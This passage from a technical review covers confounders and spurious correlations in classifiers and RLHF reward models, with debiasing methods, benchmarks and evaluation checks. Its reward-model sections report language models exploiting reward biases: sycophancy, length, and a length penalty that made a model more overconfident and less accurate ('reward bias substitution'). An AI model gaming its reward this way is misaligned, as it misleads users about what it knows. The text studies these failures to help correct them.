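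Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, since the models had not favoured these two features more than people did. The design of the new pairs supports this explanation, because the feature always appears in the losing answer and the model therefore learns to penalise it rather than ignore it. Balancing would also require pairs in which the winning answer has the feature. However, the confidence intervals for both increases include zero, so the increases could be noise, as could the small improvement for length.

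The new pairs may contain another confounder. GPT-4o rewrote every losing answer but none of the winning ones, so a reward model could learn to penalize GPT-4o's style. The test pairs would not reveal this, because both answers in each pair are rewrites.

Correcting several biases together also worked. With 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, skew fell to 45.2% for length, just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness, while the RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%. But Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models. Training a language model on the corrected scores could have exposed biases outside the five, but they did not do this.

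### Naming what should count

A developer can list what makes an answer good instead of listing the biases. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Crome, in which a language model names the attributes that should determine quality for each question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then produces two types of training pairs.

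Each causal pair contains an answer and a rewritten version in which one attribute is better or worse, with the better version marked as preferred. Making these pairs requires knowing only what decides the label, as was true of the hand-edited film reviews.

Neutral pairs correct a side effect of this rewriting. Suppose the language model makes an answer about exercise clearer and the answer becomes longer in the process. The winning answer in the causal pair is then both clearer and longer. Crome reuses the same two answers with an unrelated question, for example about the capital of Australia. Both are now useless, so the pair counts as a tie, although the difference in length remains. Crome also makes neutral pairs from the original answers. The loss for a tie is

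−½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points.

Both answers in these neutral pairs are off topic, so a reward model could learn to give all off-topic answers the same score and still favour length among relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues therefore also tried having the language model rewrite the losing answer to match the winner's content, then counting the two as a tie. This version did best on reWordBench, which tests reward models on inputs altered without changing their meaning, while pairing answers with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Every version with neutral pairs outperformed causal pairs alone.

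The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models that compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the edits for the first three rows, and Gemma-3-27B, a weaker model, made them for the last.

| Reward model built on | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
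| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, weaker editor | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.2% |

Crome's largest gains over RRM were mostly in safety and reasoning. With Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on safety was 74.7% for RRM and 87.1% for Crome. On reWordBench, Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench, only slightly less than RRM's 21.5%. Much of Crome's improvement therefore seems to come from judging answers better in general, and a smaller part from resisting irrelevant changes.

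The researchers also used the reward models to select the best of 32 answers to each RewardBench prompt. GPT-4 rated Crome's selection better in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's better in 21.9%, with the rest rated as ties. This is weaker evidence than a human comparison because language models used as judges are also biased toward length and vagueness.

Crome needs a language model that can name the right attributes and change one of them without changing the others. If the language model names thoroughness as an attribute of good answers and lengthens an answer to improve it, the causal pairs will favor length. If it omits an attribute, the edits don't change that attribute, and Joshi and He found that a classifier can then learn to ignore it. Crome limits this risk by keeping the original preference pairs in training.

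Srivastava and colleagues take the Gemma-3-27B result as a sign that the method does more than transfer the editor's knowledge. But the gain over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points, so the quality of the editor matters. Their theoretical analysis also assumes that the attributes that count never affect irrelevant features. However, making an answer clearer often changes its length, which is the problem the neutral pairs address.

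### Splitting the representation

Other methods change the reward model's internal representation instead of its training pairs. Some have to be told the bias. ODIN, for example, splits the score into one part for quality and one for length. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose a method called CausalRM that does not. It works in four steps:

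1. An encoder divides the representation of a prompt and answer into two parts. The score depends only on the first, which should contain what people care about, and a penalty limits how much information this part can hold.
2. An adversary, a small additional predictor, tries to predict people's choices from the second part.
3. The encoder learns to make the adversary fail, so that the second part contains nothing useful for predicting preferences.
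4. A decoder reconstructs the original representation from both parts, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.

The developer has to supply only ordinary preference pairs and the relative weights of the training objectives. The researchers report more accurate reward models on mathematical and dialogue tasks, better language models after training, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

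It is not obvious why the method should remove a bias, though. If people chose the longer answer more often in the training data, length helps to predict their choices. The adversary could then use any trace of length in the second part, so training would push the encoder to move length into the first part, where it affects the score. The training objective separates what predicts the label from what does not, and a confounder predicts the label by definition. The limit on the first part may help by removing weaker or redundant cues, but it would also remove a weak core feature. As with the unnamed columns P and Q, we cannot tell from the preference pairs alone which cue is the right one.

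### A length penalty with side effects

The studies by Bharadwaj and Srivastava mostly tested reward models on answers that someone else had written. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, went further and trained a language model with a corrected reward. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and a reward model from the Skywork series. From each answer's score they subtracted

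λ × (number of tokens) / 100,

where tokens are the word pieces that language models process. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated the training four times for each value. At λ = 8, shortening an answer by 34 tokens raises its score by 2.7 points.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
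| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident, and its confidence became a less reliable sign that it was right. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, accuracy fell by 15 points. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

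Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where removing the bonus for one irrelevant feature leads the language model to exploit another. Penalising length discourages the model from expressing doubt, because doing so takes extra words, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. A similar effect occurred in classifiers trained on UrbanCars, where balancing the background made networks rely more on the co-occurring object, which was also irrelevant.

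The experiment does not establish that accuracy fell for this reason. A model that writes less may also leave out facts or reasoning that would have led it to the right answer, in which case the rise in confidence would be a separate effect. Penalising overconfidence as well, and checking whether accuracy recovered, would help distinguish these explanations. The result also comes from one small language model and one reward model.

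Suppressing one feature does not always affect another that is correlated with it. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had found the writer at fault. Answers that sided with the writer were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, penalising length had no statistically significant effect on how often the model gave in to the user, even though this correlation suggested that it might increase sycophancy.

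### From edited rewards to edited data

The length penalty changes the reward without changing the preference data, while data augmentation edits the preference pairs and retrains the reward model on them. Either way, the language model is trained only on the resulting score. If that score depends less on length but still overrates confidence, the language model can exploit confidence, so the general warning also applies to data augmentation.

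Correcting a reward model with edited pairs may do a different amount of damage than a length penalty does. A penalty takes the same amount off for every token, whether the token is padding or a necessary fact. Edited pairs can be more selective. If the longer answer in each pair adds only empty phrases, the reward model can learn to penalize padding and still reward detail. But fine-tuning on the pairs can also change how the reward model scores other features, whereas subtracting a penalty leaves the rest of the score untouched. No experiment described here compared the two methods on the same language model, so the TriviaQA figures are not a reliable forecast for data augmentation.

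### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, drawn from what Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. The answers that matter are those the language model writes after training on the corrected reward, and these can be quite different from the test answers.

No score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every test answer is known. The proof uses four cases with the same reward model, correction and test set, but a different starting language model in each. Every test score is the same in all four cases, yet the outcomes after training differ.

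A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward model adds one point per unit of accuracy, length and confidence, but only accuracy is valuable. In the starting model's answers, the three traits are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and β is 1. The correction removes the points for length. Compared with training on the uncorrected reward, this lowers average length by 1 and changes the average of each other trait by minus its covariance with length.

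| Longer answers from the starting model are | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| less accurate, equally confident | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| less accurate, less confident | +0.3 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
| more accurate, less confident | +0.3 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| more accurate, equally confident | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The nonzero covariances are 0.3 or −0.3. In the third row, for example, longer answers are less confident, so the length bonus had been holding confidence down, and removing it lets confidence rise. The Llama experiment resembles this row. A fixed test set made of other models' answers contains no information about these covariances.

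The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. In the simplified version, a developer could predict the outcome by measuring the covariances in the starting model's answers. The prediction would be less reliable in practice because real reward models are not linear and training can lead to answers that the starting model almost never wrote.

Tests that only rank answers also can't detect a change in the scale of the scores, which a correction can cause as a side effect. Doubling every score leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on training as halving β. In the earlier example with lists, this would raise the share of lists from 86% to more than 99%.

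### What measurement can distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by comparing answers from two language models, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The developer must measure the change in true quality and the change in the average of every irrelevant feature other than the corrected one. The proof is short because the researchers define the outcomes by these same quantities.

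A less compute-intensive option is best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of several answers from an existing language model. The researchers recommend using at least two language models of different origins and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The comparison covers only the tracked features, so it can rule out substitution only among them. It also compares averages, so it would miss a change that makes some answers overconfident and others too hesitant.

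The researchers used best-of-N selection with five reward models to re-examine two published corrections for length. One correction estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But during training, an answer competes only with other answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now preferred shorter answers, and for three of them the new correlation was stronger than the old one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correction strengthened the same four models' preference for long answers.

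### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues classified 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to establish that its correction worked. In five of the works, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those five the drop appeared only when Lamparth's team re-examined the method. One of those two was an earlier method by some of the same researchers, and it still improved quality with four of the five reward models.

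Of the other 25 works, 12 measured the quality of the resulting language model's answers and found that it had improved, but did not track a stated list of other irrelevant features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in answer quality. These corrections may still have worked, and for many purposes a measured improvement in quality matters more than a small side effect. But none of the 30 works measured how confident the resulting language model had become, although a correction for length is likely to change its confidence.

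## When nobody knows the confounder

The remedies so far require someone to name the confounder or at least the core feature. Many published methods are presented as needing neither. They use only the inputs and labels to guess which examples break the usual link between an unknown confounder and the label, then give those examples more weight or generate more like them. Each method has to assume something about how confounders differ from core features, because the inputs and labels alone don't determine which is which.

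### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose again that we have two unnamed yes-or-no columns, P and Q, but each now agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. Half the labels are "yes", and among examples with the same label, the two columns are independent. P could be the core feature and Q a confounder, or the reverse. The training data are identical in both cases, so any method makes the same choice in both.

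Now suppose the confounder reverses in deployment and agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in deployment if P is the core feature | Accuracy in deployment if Q is the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows P | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Follows Q | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Follows both if they agree, otherwise guesses | 90% | 50% | 50% |

No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two worlds, even with more examples or a larger network. P and Q agree in 18% of the deployment cases, and both are wrong in half of those. In the other 82%, P is right 81 times out of 82 in one world and once out of 82 in the other. So for any answer a classifier gives, its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to 1.

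Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a general result in *ZIN*. When training data is pooled from several sources, another causal process would produce the same data but have one of the original confounders as a core feature.

They demonstrate the problem with two sets of coloured digits. In both, the digit's shape matches the label in 75% of the training images and its colour in 85%. In the first set, shape is the core feature, and colour matches the label in 80% of the images from one source and 90% from the other. In the second set, colour is the core feature, and shape matches the label in 80% and 70% of the images from the two sources. The confounder matches the label in only 10% of the test images.

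The table gives test accuracy for four methods. Learning from Failure (LfF, 2020) gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. EIIL, one of the methods tested on UrbanCars, uses a biased model to estimate which source each image came from. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is given the true sources and tries to learn features for which the same classifier works best on every source.

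| Method | Uses the true sources | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each method that did not use the sources failed on one of the two sets. IRM did well on both because comparing the sources reveals which feature is stable. In the first set, colour's reliability differs between the sources, while shape's stays at 75%. In the second, only shape's reliability differs. Pooling the images hides this difference.

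### What extra information has to provide

Developers often don't know which source, or environment, an example came from, but they may have other information, such as the date or place of a photograph. ZIN uses such a variable, Z, to divide the examples into environments. It trains the classifier to minimise

average loss + λ × Σₖ [Rₖ(shared classifier) − Rₖ(own classifier)],

where Rₖ is the loss in environment k. The sum measures how much a separate classifier for each environment would improve on the shared one. ZIN looks for the division that makes this penalty as large as possible, while the classifier has to find features that keep the penalty small.

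This works under two conditions, stated in terms of the conditional entropy H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the label Y that remains when X is known. This entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 when the answer is certain. ρ(Z) stands for a division based on Z.

- For every possible division, H(Y | core features, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | core features). Once the core features are known, the environment adds nothing about the label.
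- For every confounder S, some division makes H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, ρ(Z)) greater than a fixed positive amount. In other words, some division reveals that the confounder is unstable.

Suppose Z is the year an X-ray was taken. The hospital predicts the diagnosis correctly for 90% of patients in one year and 70% in the next, because referral patterns changed. The shadow predicts it correctly for 75% in both years. Across both years, the hospital's accuracy is 80%, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis. Knowing the year reduces this to 0.68 bits on average. The shadow leaves 0.81 bits whether or not the year is known, so the year meets both conditions.

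Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient, given some technical assumptions, and that their method also needs them. The method can discard a core feature if the first condition fails and keep a confounder if the second fails.

The first condition rules out dividing the examples using only their inputs and labels. Such a division could put every patient whose shadow matches the label into one environment and everyone else into another. The shadow would then always be right in the first environment and never in the second, so it would look like the least stable feature. Lin and colleagues point out that EIIL, which assigns each example its own environment weights, has this problem.

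Choosing Z therefore requires causal knowledge, because Z must not directly cause the label or be an effect of it. When Lin and colleagues predicted types of land cover from satellite data in a new region, ZIN reached 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate variables, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. They attribute the lower result with climate variables to those variables containing information about the land cover itself.

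They also trained models to recognise smiles in CelebA, with gender as the hidden confounder. Worst accuracy was 47.6% with ordinary training. It was also 47.6% when Z was one other facial attribute, but rose to 67.3% when Z was seven attributes. IRM, which used the gender records, reached 75.0%. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones, which may partly be an effect of smiling, so the improvement does not show that the first condition held.

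A second dataset can serve a similar purpose. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, train a classifier to find an attribute that predicts the label well in the training data but has a different relation to it in comparison data. If the hospital predicts the label correctly for 80% of patients in the training data and 60% in the comparison data, while the shadow does so for 75% in both, the method should identify the hospital as the confounder. But it could mistake the shadow for the confounder if blurrier images made the shadow less reliable in the comparison data.

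Han and Zou suggest that a developer could make the comparison data by resampling the training data unevenly. Resampling alone cannot supply the missing information, because in the example with P and Q, any resampling rule that uses only the data would give the same comparison set in both worlds.

### How different the environments must be

Having many environments is not enough if they are all alike. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear model in which the unstable features in environment e equal μₑ × Y plus noise. If μₑ is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the stable features. For example, five hospitals with the same mix of patients and scanners would be no more informative than one.

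If the environments do differ, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E × γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions in the input, k is the number of stable ones, E is the number of environments and γ measures how much the unstable features differ between them. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed, while doubling the number of environments only halves it.

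The formula also requires the environments to differ in every unstable direction. If the hospitals have different scanners but use portable machines in the same way, the data can reveal the scanner as a confounder but not the portable machine. With 20 dimensions, 4 of them stable, the simplest condition that guarantees success requires at least 17 environments. Fewer can be enough if the unstable features vary in a more structured way.

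In simulations, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of stable features an algorithm found. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased this share from 20% to 100%, where 20% is what picking 4 of 20 features at random would achieve. In another comparison, using ten times as many examples raised the share from 70% to 100%.

The benchmark results are harder to interpret. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the researchers treated a weaker confounder as a sign of more diverse environments, but weakening the confounder also made the task easier for every method. Even with ordinary training, which doesn't use environments, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 68% to 84%.

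Even with diverse environments, computation may still be a problem. In one simulation, an exhaustive search matched the best fast algorithm's accuracy with up to 27 times fewer examples. Zhou and colleagues also construct cases that exhaustive search can solve but that no fast algorithm can solve if an unproven assumption about computational difficulty is true. Such cases may be rare in practice.

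### Assuming that the network learns the confounder first

Most methods that infer groups assume the confounder is easier to learn than the core feature, or that it predicts the label correctly in most of the examples. Just Train Twice (JTT, 2021) trains a first model briefly, then gives the training examples that model misclassifies more weight when training a second model. If the first model predicts from the hospital in the two-hospital data, it misclassifies the 400 patients in the two small groups. Counting each of them four times balances the data.

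Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino (2024), in *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation*, use a longer record of mistakes and combine it with new images:

1. Train a network, and after each pass through the data, record which images it classifies correctly.
2. Every five passes, lower the weight of the images it often gets wrong. An image that it got wrong all five times drops from a weight of 1 to 0.2, so the network learns it even more slowly.
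3. At the end, separate the images that the network never classified correctly from all the others.
4. Train a new classifier on blends of one image from each set, and blend their labels in the same proportion. A small additional network sets the proportions so that the blends are difficult to classify.

They tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 in which each of the ten classes has a typical corruption, such as motion blur. The table shows test accuracy for each way of separating the images in the third step.

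| Share of training images with the typical corruption | Ordinary training | Random separation | Inferred separation | True separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45.2% | 50.3% | 64.6% | 66.3% |
| 98% | 30.2% | 40.4% | 57.2% | 59.4% |
| 99% | 22.7% | 29.7% | 50.6% | 54.7% |
| 99.5% | 17.9% | 21.5% | 43.7% | 49.0% |

The inferred separation was far from perfect but did almost as well as the true one. Random separation also improved on ordinary training, so some of the benefit comes from the blending itself. The corruptions fit the method's assumption, because a network can recognise most of them more easily than it can tell a truck from a car.

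On Waterbirds, the method reached 87.7% accuracy on the images that go against the correlation, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 91.4% for training with group labels. Morerio and colleagues trained without group labels, but they chose how strongly the blends favour the rarer images after comparing five values on test images whose groups were known. The other four values gave between 82.3% and 86.2% on Waterbirds, below the 86.7% reported for JTT. The method's advantage over JTT therefore depends on a choice that a developer without group labels might not have made.

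This problem is more severe for the older methods. JTT and LfF have published worst-group accuracies of 81.1% and 77.2% on CelebA, but both used group labels in the validation set to choose their settings. Without those labels, they reach only 40.6% and 24.4%, according to figures that a 2026 comparison took from an earlier paper. Both are worse than ordinary training, which reaches 44.6% in the same comparison.

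### Assuming that the confounder forms clusters

That comparison comes from *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), which presents an image generator that works without bias labels. Luo, Zhao and Liu assume that images sharing a visible confounder, such as the background, lie close together in a pretrained network's representation. They represent the images with CLIP, divide each class into clusters, and give each cluster its own artificial word. They then fine-tune the generator on prompts that contain the class and this word. The generator can thus learn to produce "a landbird of cluster 8" without anyone describing what distinguishes that cluster.

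After merging clusters whose words have become similar, SAGE generates two sets of images. The first is as large as the original training set and favours rare clusters, so a cluster with 25 images receives ten times as many new ones as a cluster with 250. SAGE trains a classifier on these and the original images. The second set contains the same number of images from every merged cluster, and SAGE uses it to retrain the classifier's last layer.

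The table gives worst-group accuracy. MetaShift contains cats and dogs whose surroundings, such as a sofa or a bicycle, go along with the animal.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| With generic generated images | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| With SAGE's first set only | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Full SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

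On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the improvement comes from retraining the last layer on the balanced set. This agrees with Hill and colleagues' finding that last-layer retraining helps when the new examples are better balanced than the old ones.

Luo and colleagues checked afterwards whether the clusters matched the confounder. On average, 93.7% of the images in a Waterbirds cluster had the same type of background, and 98.2% of those in a CelebA cluster showed people of the same gender. The Waterbirds figure is weaker evidence, because most birds of each type have the same background, so clusters formed at random within each class would already reach about 86%. Random clusters in CelebA would reach only about 58%, so the clusters there follow gender closely.

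SAGE used no group labels for training or validation, but some of its settings differ between datasets, and the paper does not explain how the researchers chose them. These settings can matter a lot. When Luo and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ordinary network for MetaShift, worst-group accuracy was 62.6% with two generated images per cluster and 73.4% with six.

SAGE is a partial exception to the rule that someone must specify the bias before generating data. It gets information about the bias from CLIP, which was pretrained on many other images and represents backgrounds and faces well. Like other general image models, CLIP may miss the traces a particular X-ray scanner leaves in its images.

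NSF, a simpler method from *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), needs no generator. It averages a trained network's internal features over each class to find the centre of the class. If the confounder dominates the representation, a waterbird on land lies closer to the landbird centre than to the waterbird centre. NSF treats such images as the minority of their class and the rest as the majority. It averages the centres of the two parts, which gives both equal influence, and learns a transformation that pulls all the images of the class towards that average. It then trains a new classifier on equal numbers of images from both parts.

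In the researchers' simple model, this separates the groups correctly if

(2p − 1) × B² > 1,

where p is the share of examples in which the confounder matches the label and B is the strength of the confounder in the representation relative to the core feature. At p = 95%, the confounder has to be only 1.05 times as strong as the core feature. At 80%, as in the two-hospital data, it has to be 1.29 times as strong, and at 60%, 2.24 times. NSF therefore works best on the strongest confounders, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not suit weaker ones.

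NSF reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA without using group labels. But it learned its transformation using the validation images, so on Waterbirds it may have benefited from their balanced backgrounds. The paper's comparison with JTT is also misleading because it lists JTT's 81.1% on CelebA as a result without group labels.

### When the assumption is false

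Group inference can do harm if the core feature is easier to learn than the shortcut. Suppose the shadow in the two-hospital data is large and the scanner's traces are faint, so JTT's first model relies on the shadow. It misdiagnoses 500 of the 2,000 patients. If the developer counts each of them three times, the shadow matches the diagnosis for 1,500 patients and contradicts it for a weighted 1,500, so it no longer predicts the diagnosis. The hospital still predicts it 80% of the time, so the second model learns the shortcut, just as it would if the developer had mistaken the shadow for a scanner fault and balanced the data on it.

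In the digits whose core feature was colour, colour predicted the label better than shape did, so a biased model would have relied on colour, and EIIL would then have treated it as the confounder. This probably explains why EIIL reached only 17.8% on those digits.

Clusters can mislead in the same way. If the sick patients form one cluster with a shadow and one without, and the healthy patients do too, generating equal numbers from each cluster makes the shadow useless for telling sick patients from healthy ones. SAGE balances whatever features form the clusters, and these can be pose, lighting or a core feature as easily as a confounder. Rare clusters may also contain nothing worth emphasising.

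Li, Liu and colleagues also tested NSF on CelebA with the usual roles swapped, making gender the label and hair colour the confounder. Worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 92.4%, while average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.8%. This is evidence that the method does not always treat gender as the confounder, but the test is mild because a model trained in the ordinary way already did well on the task.

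Wrong labels are a different problem. Suppose a confounder matches the correct label in 95% of 2,000 images, and 5% of the labels in every group are wrong. A first model that follows the confounder gets 190 images wrong according to the recorded labels. Half of these are correctly labelled images that go against the confounder, and the other half are mislabelled images that follow it. JTT would emphasise these 190 images, in which the core feature agrees with the recorded label only half the time, even if it always agrees with the correct one. The mislabelled images can also mislead methods that propose edits from a model's mistakes.

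A developer can inspect the inferred groups before using them. If the emphasised images mostly show waterbirds on land, the developer has identified the confounder and can decide whether to balance it. This is harder with scanner traces or other cues that people cannot see.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Epidemiologists cannot rule out unknown confounders either, but they can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong one would have to be to change a conclusion. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues used it to answer the suggestion that a hidden trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. If smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers and smoking did not cause lung cancer, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

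VanderWeele and Ding proposed a single number for this purpose, the E-value, in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

A risk ratio of 9 gives 9 + √72, or about 17.5. A hidden confounder equally strongly related to smoking and to lung cancer would need a risk ratio of at least 17.5 with each to explain away the whole association, beyond any confounders the study had already taken into account.

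The formula comes from a limit on how much association a confounder can create. If its risk ratio is a with the exposure and b with the disease, it can produce an apparent risk ratio of at most

a × b / (a + b − 1).

With a and b both equal to 17.5, this is 306/34, or 9. If the confounder's link to either the exposure or the outcome is weaker, the other link must be stronger. For example, if a is 30, b still has to be about 12.4. Few epidemiologists would expect to have overlooked a trait with links that strong.

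The E-value does not apply directly to classifiers. It measures how easily confounding could explain an estimated effect, but a classifier does not estimate an effect and can use any association. The argument about plausibility is also weaker for images. A strong unknown cause of lung cancer would be surprising, but images often contain strong hidden cues, such as the hospital traces that Zech and colleagues found.

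A developer can still ask a similar question about the errors. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share ε of the test cases, and no kind of case becomes more than Γ times as common in deployment. Its error rate in deployment is then at most

Γ × ε.

The hospital rule has an error rate of 20%, and all its errors are in the two small groups. If the proportions of sick and healthy patients at the two hospitals swap, these groups become four times as common, and the error rate reaches the limit of 80%. A developer could have calculated this limit without knowing that the hospital was the confounder.

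But the developer has to choose Γ, and nothing in the data indicates the right value. The limit fails if deployment includes something missing from the test data, such as a new scanner, because no finite Γ covers that. The limit can also be far too pessimistic, since it assumes that every error belongs to a kind of case that becomes more common. For a classifier with a 5% error rate and a Γ of 4, it guarantees only that the error rate will not exceed 20%.

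A method called CVaR DRO also targets this worst case, by training to minimise the loss on the hardest fraction of the examples, whatever they have in common. In the comparison by Morerio and colleagues, it reached 75.9% accuracy on the Waterbirds images that go against the correlation, only 3.3 points more than ordinary training. The hardest examples can include unusual birds and mislabelled images as well as birds on the wrong background, so much of the training may focus on examples unrelated to the confounder. If the developer has X-rays from a hospital outside the training data, they can measure the error on those instead of relying on a limit.

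## Testing whether the remedy worked

A developer may claim that a corrected model no longer relies on the hospital, and someone else then has to decide whether to use it. No single test can settle this. The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding, so a model that fails early can go back to the developer before anyone collects new data:

1. Compare the relation between label and confounder before and after balancing.
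2. Measure accuracy on every group.
3. Try to predict the confounder from the model's internal representation.
4. Edit the confounder in test images and count how many predictions change.
5. Test whether the model predicts something that the core feature cannot predict.
6. Test the model on data from a new site or a later period.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, recommends deciding what counts as a pass before seeing any results. The test data for a reward model should include answers from the language model trained with that reward model.

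### Balance tables

A balance table lists how often each label occurs with each value of the confounder. The reviewer needs one for the original data and one for the data or weights the developer actually used.

Such a table can correct a misleading description. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) used X-rays selected so that the view predicted whether a patient had a pleural effusion. In a PA view, the rays enter through the back, usually while the patient stands. In an AP view, they enter through the chest, often because the patient is too ill to stand. The bias level is the intended share of effusion cases that come from PA views.

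| Bias level | AP images with an effusion | PA images with an effusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 39.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 81.0% |

Even at 0.50, which the researchers treat as the level without bias, effusions are almost twice as common in PA images. Splitting the effusion cases about equally between the views does not make view and effusion independent, because only 38% of the images without an effusion are PA views.

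A balance table does not reveal errors in the hospital records, and separate tables for hospital and scanner can miss a combination of the two that predicts the label. To catch such combinations, the reviewer can train a simple model to predict the label from all the recorded confounders together. The model should do no better than chance on new data balanced in the same way.

### Accuracy on every group

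The developer should report the accuracy and the number of test examples for each group. If the model classifies all 10 examples in a group correctly, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its accuracy for that group is at least about 74%. To conclude that it is at least 90%, the model has to classify 29 examples without an error.

When a confounder such as age does not divide patients into natural groups, the reviewer can resample the test data until the confounder no longer predicts the label. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) did this with brain scans from the UK Biobank, drawing 2,500 test participants so that age was unrelated to heavy drinking. A standard network reached an AUC of about 0.70 on this test set, but only about 0.62 when the researchers made age predict drinking in the training data.

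### When the validation set has the same bias

A developer usually also needs group accuracy to choose among corrected models, and this is difficult when the rare groups are tiny. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five corrections on five image datasets:

- small squares whose brightness is the label, on light or dark backgrounds
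- smiling and unsmiling faces from CelebA, with a watermark whose opacity goes along with the smile
- blond and non-blond people from CelebA, with gender as the confounder
- tissue with and without breast cancer, from two hospitals that produce images in different colours
- ovarian follicles at two stages of maturity, with size as the confounder.

The first four datasets each had two versions, with 800 training and 200 validation images per version but only eight training and two validation images in each rare group. The follicle data were less extreme, with 93 training images in the smallest group. The table averages the test results over all nine versions. Methods that need group records were given correct ones.

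| Method | What it does | Average accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on a balanced set | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Uses the worst-group loss | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the confounder's direction from the internal representation | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
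| CFKD | Adds edited images whose labels a teacher has checked | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Every method helped on average, but none was reliable. CFKD did best overall, yet on one version of the cancer data it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Its advantage depends on a good teacher. For this role, Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a model trained on unbiased data, but a developer with only confounded data would not have such a model. Bender also helped develop CFKD. Deep Feature Reweighting was at a disadvantage because it had no held-out images, and in most cases it retrained on 32 images that the network already classified perfectly.

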